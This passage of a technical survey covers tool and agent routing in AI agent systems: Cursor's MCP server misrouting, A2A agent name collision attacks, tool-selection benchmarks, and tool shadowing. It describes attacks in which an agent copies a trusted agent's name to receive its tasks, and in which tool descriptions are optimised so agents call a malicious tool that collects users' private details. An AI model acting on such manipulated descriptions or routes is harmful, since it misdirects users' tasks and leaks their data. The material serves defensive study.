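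These mistakes were fairly easy to notice because the tools needed different arguments or returned obviously different data. Two copies of the same server are harder to tell apart. The user who started *Support for multiple instances of the same MCP* in June 2025 had connected two ClickHouse databases in different regions and found that both connections reached the same machine. Another user later worked out that Cursor was routing by the tool's short name alone and that the same kind of setup worked in Claude Desktop.

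In *MCP Tool Routing Ignores Server Name*, a user had two accounts with Snowflake, a data storage service, but every query went to one of them and ran normally. The user confirmed the fault by querying each account's identity and getting the same answer twice. The servers' names, `snowflake_nonphi` and `snowflake_deid`, suggest that the accounts held health data of different sensitivity. If so, a query on the wrong account could also have been a privacy problem.

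The most alarming report, *CRITICAL BUG* (November 2025), came from a user who ran commands through Cursor with full administrator rights on several machines. Commands meant for one machine were running on another. The user guessed that Cursor was storing short names where it needed full ones, and proposed a table of full names that raises an error if two are the same. Cursor's staff replied that the analysis looked accurate and escalated the report. In *Cursor MCP server subsystem is totally SNAFU*, from the same month, they confirmed that engineers were tracking the fault as a high priority. Cursor gave the behaviour a much milder label, "functional issue", when Li and Gao reported it.

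Cursor's version 2.3.21, built on 2 January 2026, fixed the fault for some users, including the one with two Snowflake accounts, but everyone who confirmed the fix ran their servers on their own machines. In *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system*, a developer using version 2.3.34 had a separate remote server for each customer of a business system, and every call still went to one customer's server. Staff suggested that the fix might not have covered remote servers. In *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools*, another user reported wrong calls in version 2.3.41, and staff answered that version 2.4 should solve the problem.

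By version 2.6.21, built on 21 March 2026, the symptom had changed. The user in *Multiple HTTP MCP servers in one project* had two remote database servers that both appeared as connected in the settings, but the agent could use only one. Calls to the other failed with a message that the server "does not exist", and giving the tools different names did not help. Staff described the earlier fix as partial and confirmed only for local servers. They could offer only workarounds, such as running one server at a time.

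This is still a fault, but a failed query does less harm than one that silently runs on the wrong database. It also seems to have a different cause. The call now identifies a server as well as a tool, but the agent's session doesn't include one of the servers.

A redesign of how Cursor presents tools may be behind the change. Katz explains in *Dynamic context discovery* that Cursor now writes tool descriptions to files, with one folder for each server, and the model looks up the descriptions it needs. The main purpose was to shorten the model's input, and in runs that called an MCP tool the redesign cut the total by 46.9%. Cursor's developers also considered a single searchable index of all tools, but chose folders to keep each server's tools together. The folders also preserve the link between a tool and its server, which the old resolver discarded. Zapier's help page now lists the editor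 as Grok Build, with Cursor in brackets, so later reports may use the new name.

### Agents that share a name

Hosts also look up other agents by name. Agents use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to find one another and hand over tasks, often between organisations. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a document listing its name, its abilities and the address where it receives tasks. A host reads the cards and makes each remote agent available locally, for example as a tool in the model's list.

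A2A describes the name on an agent's card as human-readable text and does not require it to be unique. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kumar, 2026) studies what happens when two agents use the same name. Suppose a company has a trusted agent called `payments` and has also admitted a partner's agent for an unrelated job. If the partner changes the name on its agent's card to `payments`, the company's next payment task may go to the partner, even though the partner hasn't stolen a password or broken into the trusted agent.

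Such an attack needs all five of these conditions:

1. **Both agents are inside.** The host, or a registry or messaging system that it uses, has admitted both. A duplicate name does not get an agent admitted.
2. **The attacker controls a name.** They run one of the admitted agents, or have taken one over, and can change its card.
3. **The lookup favours the attacker's agent.** It has to come first under a first-match rule, or last where later entries replace earlier ones. In a messaging system, it has to be able to use the route that belongs to the name.
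4. **Something routes by the name.** A program that always sends tasks to a fixed address is unaffected.
5. **The two agents have different permissions.** If both may see the same data and do the same jobs, a mix-up may only make the system less reliable.

A stranger on the internet can't meet the first condition, but marketplaces and partner networks easily can, because they exist to bring agents from different owners into one system.

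### How seven frameworks sent tasks to the wrong agent

Kumar tested seven open-source implementations from six organisations. In most of the tests, Kumar set up two harmless agents with the same name, asked the implementation to contact the trusted one, and recorded which agent's connection it used. Six of the seven chose the untrusted agent. The seventh, Solace Agent Mesh, gave both agents the same route.

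| Implementation | What the agent's name becomes | Which duplicate receives the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google ADK for Python | A local agent name | The first |
| Google ADK for TypeScript | A local agent name | The first |
| BeeAI Framework | A tool for handing over tasks | The first |
| UiPath LangChain | A tool | The last |
| Mozilla Any-Agent | A tool | The last |
| AutoDev | The key to a stored connection | The last |
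| Solace Agent Mesh | A registry key and a message route | Depends on the messaging system |

Kumar kept an implementation in the sample only if it used a card's name to route tasks and failed to stop duplicates. This rule excludes safe frameworks by design, so seven out of seven is not a failure rate. The study does show that independent teams made the same mistake in several different ways.

The flaw took four forms. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, arranges its agents in a tree. If two agents share a name, the Python and TypeScript versions keep both and return the first one they reach. UiPath, BeeAI and Any-Agent turn each remote agent into a tool and derive the tool's name from the agent's card, so two agents with the same name produce tools with the same name.

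AutoDev starts with a separate address for each agent, but after reading the cards it stores the connections by agent name. The second `payments` connection then overwrites the first, including its address. This is the last-registration rule again, although AutoDev had the information to avoid the mistake before it replaced the key.

Solace sends tasks through a message broker, a program that holds messages in queues until the right recipient collects them. Solace uses an agent's name for both its queue and its registry entry, so the two agents share one queue. Depending on the broker's settings, the untrusted agent might receive the message, act as a backup or block delivery to the trusted one. Kumar confirmed that Solace sends the task to the shared route but did not run a full broker to see which agent would collect it.

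The two Google results show that the lookup is unsafe, but not that an outsider can exploit it. Kumar supplied the duplicate local names by hand. Google's code includes a helper that takes local names from Agent Cards, but Kumar did not show that an ordinary agent could get the necessary record into a real Google Cloud project.

Some tests isolated the cause by comparing shared names with different ones. When Kumar gave AutoDev's second agent a different name, the task went to the right place. The UiPath and BeeAI tests had no such comparison. Kumar also tested A2A's official sample code without a model. In both sample paths tested, the task went to the wrong agent when the names matched, to the right one when they differed, and nowhere when the code refused duplicates. This is strong evidence that the name lookup alone can misdirect a task.

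The official samples may have helped spread the flaw, since at least six paths in them store connections under the card's name. In a GitHub search for the exact line of code that does this, the first 100 matches came from 83 public repositories. Many of these are copies, tutorials or workshop exercises, so the results are evidence that developers reuse the pattern, but not of how many live systems are vulnerable.

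### What the wrong agent receives

The wrong agent gets the task and whatever the host sends with it, which may include parts of documents or the conversation. It can also answer in the trusted agent's place. For example, an impostor called `payments` could report that it had paid an invoice, and the host would treat the answer as if it came from the real `payments` agent.

Kumar looked for worse outcomes and mostly did not find them. None of the six client-style frameworks sent the trusted agent's credential to the other agent. The lookup usually selected the wrong agent's whole connection, including its address and settings, rather than attaching one agent's credential to another's address. The frameworks avoided the leak for different reasons, not always by design. AutoDev had no setting for separate credentials in the part Kumar tested, so there was nothing to leak.

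Solace could be an exception because it attaches the caller's configuration to each message, and that configuration can include the user's identity or access tokens. Whether the wrong agent obtains them depends on what the company has put in the configuration and who can collect messages from the queue.

The untrusted agent also never gained direct use of the trusted agent's tools. In UiPath and BeeAI, though, its answer went to a model with access to a tool belonging to the host, and the model then called that tool, as Kumar had scripted it to do. The test therefore shows that a malicious answer can reach a model that might act on it, but does not measure how often a real model would. Kumar argues against giving the flaw a single severity score because the harm depends on what a particular company sends and to whom.

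### Seven designs that avoided the fault

Kumar also examined seven implementations in which a duplicate name did not silently redirect a task. Five of them refuse duplicates at some point: Microsoft's Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's Agent Framework for Python, Google's ADK for Java and for Go, and the Strands Agents kit for TypeScript. Strands also rejects different names that become identical after the software cleans them up. In at least one other language, Google's ADK did let a duplicate name silently redirect a task, so a single product can handle duplicates differently depending on the programming language.

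Another implementation, python-a2a, accepts both agents and adds a suffix to the later one's name. This prevents one agent from silently replacing the other, but, as with ToolUniverse's numbered names, which agent gets the plain name may depend on the loading order.

Agno routes tasks by an identifier that the operator controls, and the name on the card doesn't affect where a task goes. This design is the closest to the one Kumar recommends.

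Agno's handling of duplicate tools is weaker. *Catch duplicate tool names before they cause silent conflicts* (Solanky, 2026) announces that Agno's software now warns developers when they register two tools with the same name. Previously, one tool hid the other. The warning will save developers some debugging, but Kumar argues that a warning doesn't protect anyone if the system carries on with the ambiguous name. In Kumar's test, Google's ADK for Python printed a warning about the duplicate and then contacted the wrong agent.

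### Who should fix it

Kumar divides the responsibility among three parties. The protocol provides no stable identifier and no rule for duplicate names. The framework chooses a destination based on a name meant for people to read. The deployer, the company that runs the system, decides which agents to admit and what data to send them.

Framework developers seem to bear the largest share of the blame, because they can fix the fault without waiting for anyone else. The seven safe designs work without changes to A2A. Deployers can vet agents before admitting them, but an agent can change its name later, and deployers may have no way of knowing how the framework handles duplicate names. If only deployers were to blame, every company would have to discover the lookup rule for itself, much as Cursor's users did.

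A change to the protocol would still help. Issue 1014, a 2025 proposal to the A2A project, would add a permanent identifier to the card, because agents' names are not guaranteed to be unique and can change when a company rebrands. With a standard field, different frameworks could recognise the same agent after its name changed. There would also need to be a check on who may use each identifier, because an attacker who can copy a name can copy an identifier too. Kumar therefore wants the host to tie the identifier to something the agent can't simply claim, such as the address the operator configured or a signing key the host expects.

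Kumar proposes that the host should assign each agent a fixed identifier at enrolment and route every task by it. Names should appear in menus and in the text that the model reads, but should not determine where a task goes or what the recipient may do. Any older part of the system that can only work with names should reject duplicates, including names that become identical after reformatting. The host should also confirm which agent it is contacting before it attaches any credentials, and a message broker should use the same identifier for its queues.

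The approach works for tools as well as agents. Kumar classifies the fault as CWE-706, the entry for incorrectly resolved names in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry covers software in which a name resolves to something outside the intended party's control. Cursor's old resolver fits that description whenever the two servers have different owners.

Developers can easily test for the fault. Kumar suggests registering two agents with the same name but different addresses, then repeating the test with the order reversed. The system should either refuse the second agent or deliver each task to the intended address both times. The reversal matters because a resolver that picks the first match will pass in one of the two orders by luck.

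Even when each agent has a stable identifier, the names shown to the model must be distinct. A person can pick between two agents called `payments` if the menu also shows who runs them. But if the model returns only `payments`, the host can't determine which agent the model selected.

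## How well models choose among similar tools: benchmark evidence

Once a host gives every tool a distinct name, it can run whichever one the model chooses, but the model may still choose the wrong one. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with known correct calls, to measure how well models choose. Models do well when the list is short and the tools are unrelated, and somewhat worse when the list includes tools similar to the correct one. Few benchmarks test a choice between two `send_email` tools that could both fulfill the request.

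### Retrieving a short list, then selecting from it

An agent with ten tools can show the model all ten definitions, but larger collections take up too much of the model's input. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) before the user had asked for anything. Hosts with many tools therefore often split the choice between two components. A retriever scores every tool's definition against the request, and the host keeps the N highest-scoring tools. The language model, called the selector, then reads those N definitions and chooses one tool. In *AgentWeave* (2026), the application can first remove any tools that the user's role or the company's policy rules out.

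The simplest retrievers match words. BM25, a common one, scores a tool by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. Embedding retrievers convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on the MetaTool benchmark. BM25 ranked the right tool first for 33% of requests, and an embedding retriever did so for 60%. For some of the tools, BM25 had few shared words to match, as when a request about time dilation called for a tool named `reflect_notes`.

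If the retriever leaves the right tool off the short list, it has failed, and the selector can do no better than decline. If the right tool is on the list and the model picks another, the selector has failed. In the example of the report for Dana, server B's claim to be the best way to send reports could cause either failure. It could push the company's own tool off the short list, or lead the model to pick B when both are listed.

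The model can only use what the tool definitions contain. When names are similar, the descriptions may distinguish the tools. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) isolates the effect of descriptions by giving the tools of equivalent servers random identifiers as names, so the model must choose by description alone. When descriptions also overlap, the schemas may help, since a tool that accepts a team and a league suits a question about one team better than a tool that accepts only a league. Two copies of the same server have identical definitions, so the model can tell them apart only by a label from the host.

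### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a call

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) describes a test of tool calls that has become standard. Its checker parses the model's call into a syntax tree and compares it with a reference answer. The function name has to match, and each argument needs the right type and an accepted value, but the arguments can be in any order. Because the checker doesn't have to run the functions, the method can cover thousands of them.

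BFCL has had four versions, according to Gorilla's installation page for the project, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. The first tested single-turn calls. Later versions added functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, multi-turn conversations, and tasks that need web search or memory. The project's package is `bfcl-eval`, which is unrelated to the package called `bfcl`.

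EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, the documentation of a separate testing tool, lists the subsets in the current version. These are the ones that test choice or restraint:

| Subset | What the model faces | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `multiple`, `live_multiple` | Several functions, one of which fits | Call that one |
| `irrelevance`, `live_irrelevance` | No function that fits | Make no call |
| `multi_turn_miss_func` | A conversation in which a needed function is missing at first | Wait until it is available |
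| `multi_turn_miss_param` | A request without a necessary detail | Ask for the detail |

The choice in `multiple` is often easy. Each task offers two to four functions (*Brief Is Better*, 2026), which may have little in common. In an example from *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026), the user asks for the area of a circle and the model must choose between `geometry.area_circle` and `plot_sine_wave`.

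Even small models now score highly on this subset. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (October 2026) reported that a small model scored 94.5% on `multiple` before any extra training, and 95.5% on simple Python calls with one function. Refusal was harder to preserve, and after extra training on other tool tasks the model correctly declined only 75.0% of irrelevant requests. In the failures the researchers sampled, it called the function closest in topic and made up the missing arguments.

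The researchers then tried two remedies. Training the model to decline when a tool was absent didn't help, because BFCL always offers some function with a plausible name, and refusals on the `live` requests fell from 74.4% to 66.4%. Training it on cases where a similar but unsuitable tool was present raised refusals from 75.0% to 89.6%, about where the model had started. A model may therefore need to train on such cases to learn when to refuse a tool.

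A model's overall BFCL score is weak evidence of how well it chooses among similar tools. EvalScope's formula gives 40% of the weight to web search and memory, 30% to multi-turn conversations, and 30% to all single-turn calls and refusals. The `multiple` category is only a small part of that last 30%.

The scores also contain errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 200 BFCL verdicts on the model MiniMax-M2.7, and the experts disagreed with 40. Some tasks failed because of punctuation or details unrelated to the request. These examples come from conversations, which BFCL scores by comparing the final state of a simulated system, so its verdicts on a single choice of function may well be more reliable.

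### Unfamiliar names and the PA-Tool method

Two 2024 benchmarks tested tool choice more directly. MetaTool, by Huang and colleagues, has one subset in which the model must distinguish tools with overlapping functions and another in which no suitable tool exists. RoTBench, by Ye and colleagues, has 105 test cases and 568 tools, and alters the tools' names at four levels of severity, for instance by spelling them backwards.

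Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, ran several models on both benchmarks. They also tested PA-Tool, their method for giving tools names that suit a particular model. These are percentages of correct choices, with RoTBench's names unaltered except by PA-Tool:

| Model | MetaTool, similar tools | MetaTool, no suitable tool | RoTBench, one turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
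| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.6 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.0 | 89.2 | 82.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.6 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 53.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with PA-Tool | 70.4 | 66.0 | 68.6 |

The larger models got between two-thirds and four-fifths of the similar-tool cases right, well below the small model's 94.5% on BFCL's `multiple`. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of similarity alone, but it does show that a score depends heavily on which other tools are in the list.

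PA-Tool addresses a common mistake of small models, which is to call a tool that doesn't exist because its name is what they would have expected. The method finds the expected name as follows:

1. It shows the model a tool's description and asks for a name, 32 times, with some randomness.
2. For each suggestion, it counts how many of the other suggestions are nearly the same. Two names count as nearly the same if the number of single-character edits between them is at most a fifth of the length of the longest suggestion.
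3. It picks the suggestion with the most near matches and records which original name it replaces.

For example, if the longest suggestion has 15 characters, names up to three edits apart are near matches, so `send_email`, `send_mail` and `sendEmail` would each count as support for the others. The idea is that a model repeatedly suggests names it saw often in training.

Calls to invented tools fell by 80%. Most of the other results are also positive. With the smallest Qwen model, however, PA-Tool slightly lowered the score on tasks that needed several tools, and on similar tools it scored lower than names written by two human annotators (50.0% against 54.6%).

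Familiar names, which are meant to help the model choose, can collide in a collection with many publishers. Two email tools with similar descriptions, for example, will tend to get the same name. Lee and colleagues use a priority rule to keep the names distinct. The host also needs a separate record of names for each model, because the preferred names come from the model itself.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) continued with RoTBench's question by renaming three tools at several points in a model's training. For example, it changed `search_map_coordinates` to `search_for_map_coordinates` or `lookup_location_latlong`. In one set of results, when this tool was renamed, the model kept 82% of its original accuracy before training and 90% after 400 training steps. Renaming `get_adult_cost_by_name` did no harm before training, but after 400 steps it cut accuracy to 88% of the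 original. Training can apparently make a model depend on the exact tool names used in training.

*ToolRobustBench* (2026) alters descriptions as well, removing phrases that directly match the request, and tests whether models confuse similar tools such as `search_email` and `summarize_email`. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies tools whose interfaces change after deployment but whose function stays the same.

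### Adding related tools to the list

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) measured the effect of similar tools by adding some to 200 test cases from BFCL. One model wrote requests related to the original request in each case, and another wrote tools to answer them. For example, a question about the most points scored in a single basketball game was given additional tools for career points and historical records. The average number of tools per test case rose from 2.7 to 5.6.

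All nine models did worse with the longer tool lists. Excluding Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose published figures contradict each other, scores fell by between 1 percentage point (Qwen2.5-72B) and 7.5 points (Granite 3.1 8B). Depending on the model, 23% to 56% of the new failures were calls to the wrong function, and most of the rest had wrong arguments or too many calls. Even for Granite, adding three related tools caused a wrong choice in roughly one case in 25.

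The study also exposed a weakness in BFCL's scoring. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reworded the requests and kept the original tools, scores fell by much more, but 70–90% of the errors came from argument values that the checker didn't recognise. For example, it accepted "Miami" and "Miami, Florida", but not "Miami, FL". A lower BFCL score can therefore reflect unrecognised argument values rather than worse tool choice, so it helps to check which part of the call failed.

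Repantis and colleagues studied the length of the list of tools shown to the model. They pooled 370 functions from BFCL's simple tasks, ranked them with BM25 for each of 120 test requests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick exactly one from the resulting shortlist. One method always showed five tools, while another used a small program that went down the ranking and decided after each tool whether to stop.

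They trained the program with a score that corrects for luck. If a list of K tools from a collection of N contains the right tool with probability P, its score in bits is:

```
bits over random = log2( P / (K / N) )
```

K/N is the chance that a random list of the same length would contain the one right tool. In the main retrieval experiment, a list of 20 tools contained the right one 87.5% of the time, which is about 4.0 bits better than chance. A list of 50 contained it 90.8% of the time but was only about 2.7 bits better than chance, because a random list of 50 is much more likely to include the right tool. Once longer lists no longer raise the success rate, each doubling of the length reduces the advantage over chance by one bit.

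| List shown to Claude | Right tool on the list | Right choice when it was there | Right choice overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Variable, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Five tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues emphasise the third column, where accuracy is 93.1% with the variable lists and 87.1% with five tools. But these figures count only requests where the right tool was on the list, and the variable lists more often left it out when it was hard to find, so the two figures cover different requests. Over all 120 requests, the results were nearly the same, with 88 right choices for five tools and 86 for the variable lists.

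A fairer comparison uses the 78 requests for which BM25 ranked the right tool first, since every list then contained it. Claude was right all 78 times with one tool, as it had no alternative, and 74 times with five. The extra tools therefore led to four mistakes, but missing the right tool does more harm. On the 23 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, Claude chose correctly 14 times with the five-tool list and about 11 times with the variable lists.

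Shorter lists are still useful if the retriever reliably keeps the right tool on them. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) proposes a different way to shorten them. Its method works out which actions must come before others and shows the model only tools that can run now and bring the task closer to its goal. If the task were to email a report, this would hide the email tool until the report exists, but it wouldn't distinguish server A's `send_email` from server B's.

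In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) found that when three small open models chose the wrong tool from a crowded prompt, they usually had not overlooked the right one. The models chose the wrong function in 198 of 900 attempts at `live_multiple` tasks. Chen measured attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. In 80% of the failures, the right tool had more attention than any other tool on the list, compared with 21% by chance. Moving the right tool to the top of the list fixed only 18% of the failures.

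Chen's test forced the models to choose by scoring each function name separately. The same models named the right function 92.9% of the time when they wrote their calls freely, compared with 78.0% in the forced test, so the format probably caused some of the failures. The result is still a reason for host developers not to expect much from reordering the list.

### When two tools would both work

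Most benchmarks label one tool as correct for each request. This is reasonable if no other tool can do the job, but large collections often contain substitutes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, describe a request for historical events on a certain date. The benchmark labels only `QueryHistoryToday` as correct, so choosing any of four other tools that provide the same information counts as a miss.

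Zhu and colleagues looked for such substitutes in 7,360 requests from Tool-DE, a retrieval benchmark. They used one language model to divide each request into single-tool steps, a retriever to find 20 candidates for each step, and a second model to judge which candidates could replace the labelled tool. A third model checked that the tools in each combination could work together. For 67.9% of the steps, they found at least one substitute that the benchmark would have marked wrong.

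When substitutes also counted as correct, the average score of eight retrievers rose by 5 to 7 points. Scores could not have fallen, because the original answers still counted, so only the size of the rise is informative. The correction also reduced the apparent benefit of training a retriever for tools, from 6.4 points to 4.5 for a small model and from 7.2 to 3.8 for a larger one. Some of that benefit evidently came from learning which of several good answers the benchmark counted as correct. Models judged the substitutes mainly from documentation, so some substitutes may not work in practice.

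The same problem may affect the test with Claude. The pooled BFCL functions include `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`, but Repantis and colleagues count only one function as right for each request. Some of the calls counted as Claude's mistakes with five tools may therefore have been ones that would have worked. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor avoided this by deleting any new tool that was too similar to the original. This makes their scores easier to interpret, but it excludes the case of two interchangeable email tools.

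*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) counts near-duplicate tools in benchmarks and in real servers. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the official MCP registry, could start 195 of them, and collected 2,766 tools. After removing exact repeats, Afsar compared the tools by the words in their names and descriptions.

| Collection | Exact repeats in the raw data | Near-duplicates afterwards | Near-duplicates across servers or tasks |
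| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real MCP servers | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFCL v4 | 68.8% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| UltraTool | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

BFCL has many near-duplicate functions, but almost all of them are in separate tasks. A model sees only the current task's functions, so it rarely has to choose between near-duplicates. Those from separate tasks appear together only when researchers pool the functions, as Repantis and colleagues did.

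The zero for real servers is consistent with Microsoft's finding that 32 servers offered a tool called `search`, because Afsar compared names and descriptions together. Two tools called `search` with differently worded descriptions would count as distinct, as would any tools that do the same job but are described in different words. The zero therefore shows that independent publishers rarely copy each other's text, but their tools may still do the same job.

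A benchmark that accepts every working substitute would count either server A or server B as correct, because both can send the report to Dana, but only server A is acceptable to the company. To test for this, the reference answer would need to account for who runs each tool and what the user has authorised, as well as what the tool does.

### Benchmarks built on real MCP servers

Newer benchmarks use real servers and longer tool lists. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks on 36 servers with 220 tools, and adds plausible wrong tools to each task. MCPAgentBench draws on 9,714 servers and 20,000 tools, according to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026). However, its distractors are irrelevant tools, which are easier to reject than similar ones.

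Most of these benchmarks score whether the agent completes a task, so it is hard to tell how often the agent chose the wrong tool. Many also use a language model as the judge. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one of them, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same model and the same 95 tasks, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour varied between runs, and so did the judge's criteria, which the benchmark generates each time. Experts also disagreed with 29 of the 95 verdicts they reviewed. A difference of a few points between two models on a single run is therefore very little evidence that one is better.

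Even a reliable benchmark score would cover only a small part of the available tools. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, about 6,000 for every tool in *MCP-Atlas*. In an open collection, publishers can also add tools after the test and write descriptions meant to get those tools chosen. A benchmark with a fixed list of honestly described tools can't test how a model would respond to this, though LLMCert-T adds adversarial competing tools to BFCL. A model can also choose the correct tool and have its call sent to the wrong server, as happened with Cursor's routing fault.

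The experiments on similar tools also used models that are no longer the strongest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the newest in the tests of list length, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor used models from 2024. Today's best models probably make fewer mistakes when the definitions contain enough information to choose. But a stronger model has no additional information to use when two definitions are identical or only the user knows the deciding fact.

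### Asking the user

In those cases the model can ask, for example, "Should I send this from your company account or through the newsletter service?" Most scoring gives it little reason to ask. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) argue in *The "I Don't Know" Filter* that common metrics encourage models to make a tool call even when they are uncertain. They propose a metric that counts the harm from wrong calls, and a small trainable filter that estimates the model's uncertainty and blocks doubtful calls. A host could ask the user a question when the filter blocks a call.

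An agent should ask the user which tool to use if the answer would settle the choice and p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the model's choice is wrong, L is the harm from a wrong call and c is the inconvenience of interrupting the user. If sending the report through the wrong company is 100 times as bad as answering a question, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1%. If a search only reads public data, the agent can usually try one tool and then the other.

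The available benchmarks measure related skills. BFCL's `multi_turn_miss_param` tests whether a model notices a missing detail, such as an email without a recipient. When2Call, a 2025 benchmark listed in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), tests whether the model should use a tool at all. Neither measures how often a model asks which of two suitable tools the user meant, or how often the user's answer leads to the right call. Training for one kind of caution can weaken another. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, near-miss training restored refusals but made the model worse at confirmation with unfamiliar tools.

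The question also has to include who runs each service, because users learn as little from `send_email` alone here as they do in a confirmation box. The host can supply this information more reliably than the model, which may have only the publishers' own descriptions.

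## Tool descriptions that divert the choice or change how another tool is used

Publishers write the tool descriptions that a model reads, and they can benefit from its choice. A publisher can use a description to draw calls to its own tool. For example, the model may email Dana through server B because server B's description claims to be the best way to send reports. A description can also change how the model uses another publisher's tool, for example by making the model send the company's email to a different address. Security researchers call this tool shadowing, and it can work even if the agent never calls the tool with the manipulative description.

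### One prompt with many authors

Both effects are possible because the host puts every tool definition into the same prompt, even though MCP keeps servers apart in software. Brackets and field names separate the definitions, but they are only text and can't prevent a sentence in one definition from affecting whether or how the model uses another tool. Training can make a model less likely to follow such a sentence, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore it.

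Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, write the model's choice as a probability that depends on the whole prompt:

```
P( call to tool t | system prompt + all tool definitions + user's request )
```

Adding a tool changes the middle term, so it can change the probability of every call, including calls to tools from other publishers.

### The meanings of "shadowing"

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) uses "shadowing" to mean that a malicious server's tool description changes how the agent behaves towards a trusted tool. Others use the word more loosely. A definition on Willison's weblog covers a malicious server that overrides or intercepts calls to a trusted server. kayssel's *MCP Security* uses it for registering a tool under the same name as a trusted tool, and gives Invariant Labs' attack on a WhatsApp server as the example. But the malicious tool in that attack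 had a different name and relied on its description.

These attacks need different remedies. Unique names and a correct resolver stop one tool from intercepting calls meant for another, but they don't help when a description causes the model to change the recipient of an email. So it is clearer to use "shadowing" only in Invariant Labs' sense and call same-name imitation "tool squatting".

### Choosing the tool with the highest score

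Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, use a simple model of how tools compete. The agent behaves as if it gave each tool a score S and called the tool with the highest one:

```
chosen tool = argmax over t of S(request, observations, system prompt, metadata of t)
```

The metadata are simply the tool's definition. An attacker can't see S, but can try a definition on sample requests and measure p, the share of requests for which the agent picks the tool. Mo and colleagues automated this. A language model writes a batch of definitions, the software measures p for each, and the best ones become parents of the next batch. The ranking also rewards improvement:

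```
V = p + λ (p − p_parent)
```

With λ = 0.5, a definition that wins 60% of requests, up from its parent's 30%, has a value of 0.75. It ranks above a definition that wins 70% and whose parent also won 70%, so the search favours definitions that are still improving.

In this model, each tool's score S depends only on that tool's metadata. A description can raise its own tool's score, but it can't lower a rival's score or change the arguments in calls to the rival. The model therefore describes competition between tools reasonably well but can't represent shadowing.

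Mo and colleagues tested the attack in ten simulated work settings, such as portfolio management. Each agent had an invented user's personal details and instructions not to disclose them, and the malicious tool took those details as arguments. In targeted attacks, the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which the agent called the malicious tool, with and without added system prompt rules to reject suspicious tools.

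| Model | Targeted | Targeted, with rules | Untargeted | Untargeted, with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 89.0 | 83.1 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 90.4 | 76.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5 | 94.5 | 39.0 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 77.1 | 23.1 | 11.2 |

The attacker's knowledge mattered a great deal for Qwen and GPT-4o-mini. The automated search mattered less, since targeted attacks still succeeded 72% to 90% of the time when Mo and colleagues just asked a language model to write attractive metadata.

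The rules helped more against untargeted attacks, cutting their success rate by 6 to 22 points. Another defence, rewriting the user's request to remove injected instructions, made almost no difference to targeted attacks, presumably because the misleading text was in the tool list. Targeted attacks still succeeded 81% to 88% of the time when the tools were delivered through MCP.

The three open models completed at least 97% of their tasks during targeted attacks without added defences, so a user would usually have seen a finished task. The attack success rate counts any call to the malicious tool, so it doesn't show how often these calls replaced calls to a legitimate tool.

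### Ordinary advertising

A publisher can win calls without a search program. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) added one sentence of praise and encouragement to a tool's description. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used the tool more than seven times as often as identical tools with the original description.

Sneh and colleagues measured the effect on real services. They took ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five suitable services for each. An unbiased agent would pick each service about 20% of the time. One language model then rewrote a service's name and description up to ten times, using its share of 100 requests as feedback. For comparison, they also tested a fixed set of promotional sentences. These are the average percentages of requests that the promoted service won, before and after the host paraphrased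 every description in neutral language:

| Model | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, paraphrased | ToolTweak tuned against paraphrasing | Fixed sentences | Fixed sentences, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6 | 48.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.6 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 76.4 | 37.5 |
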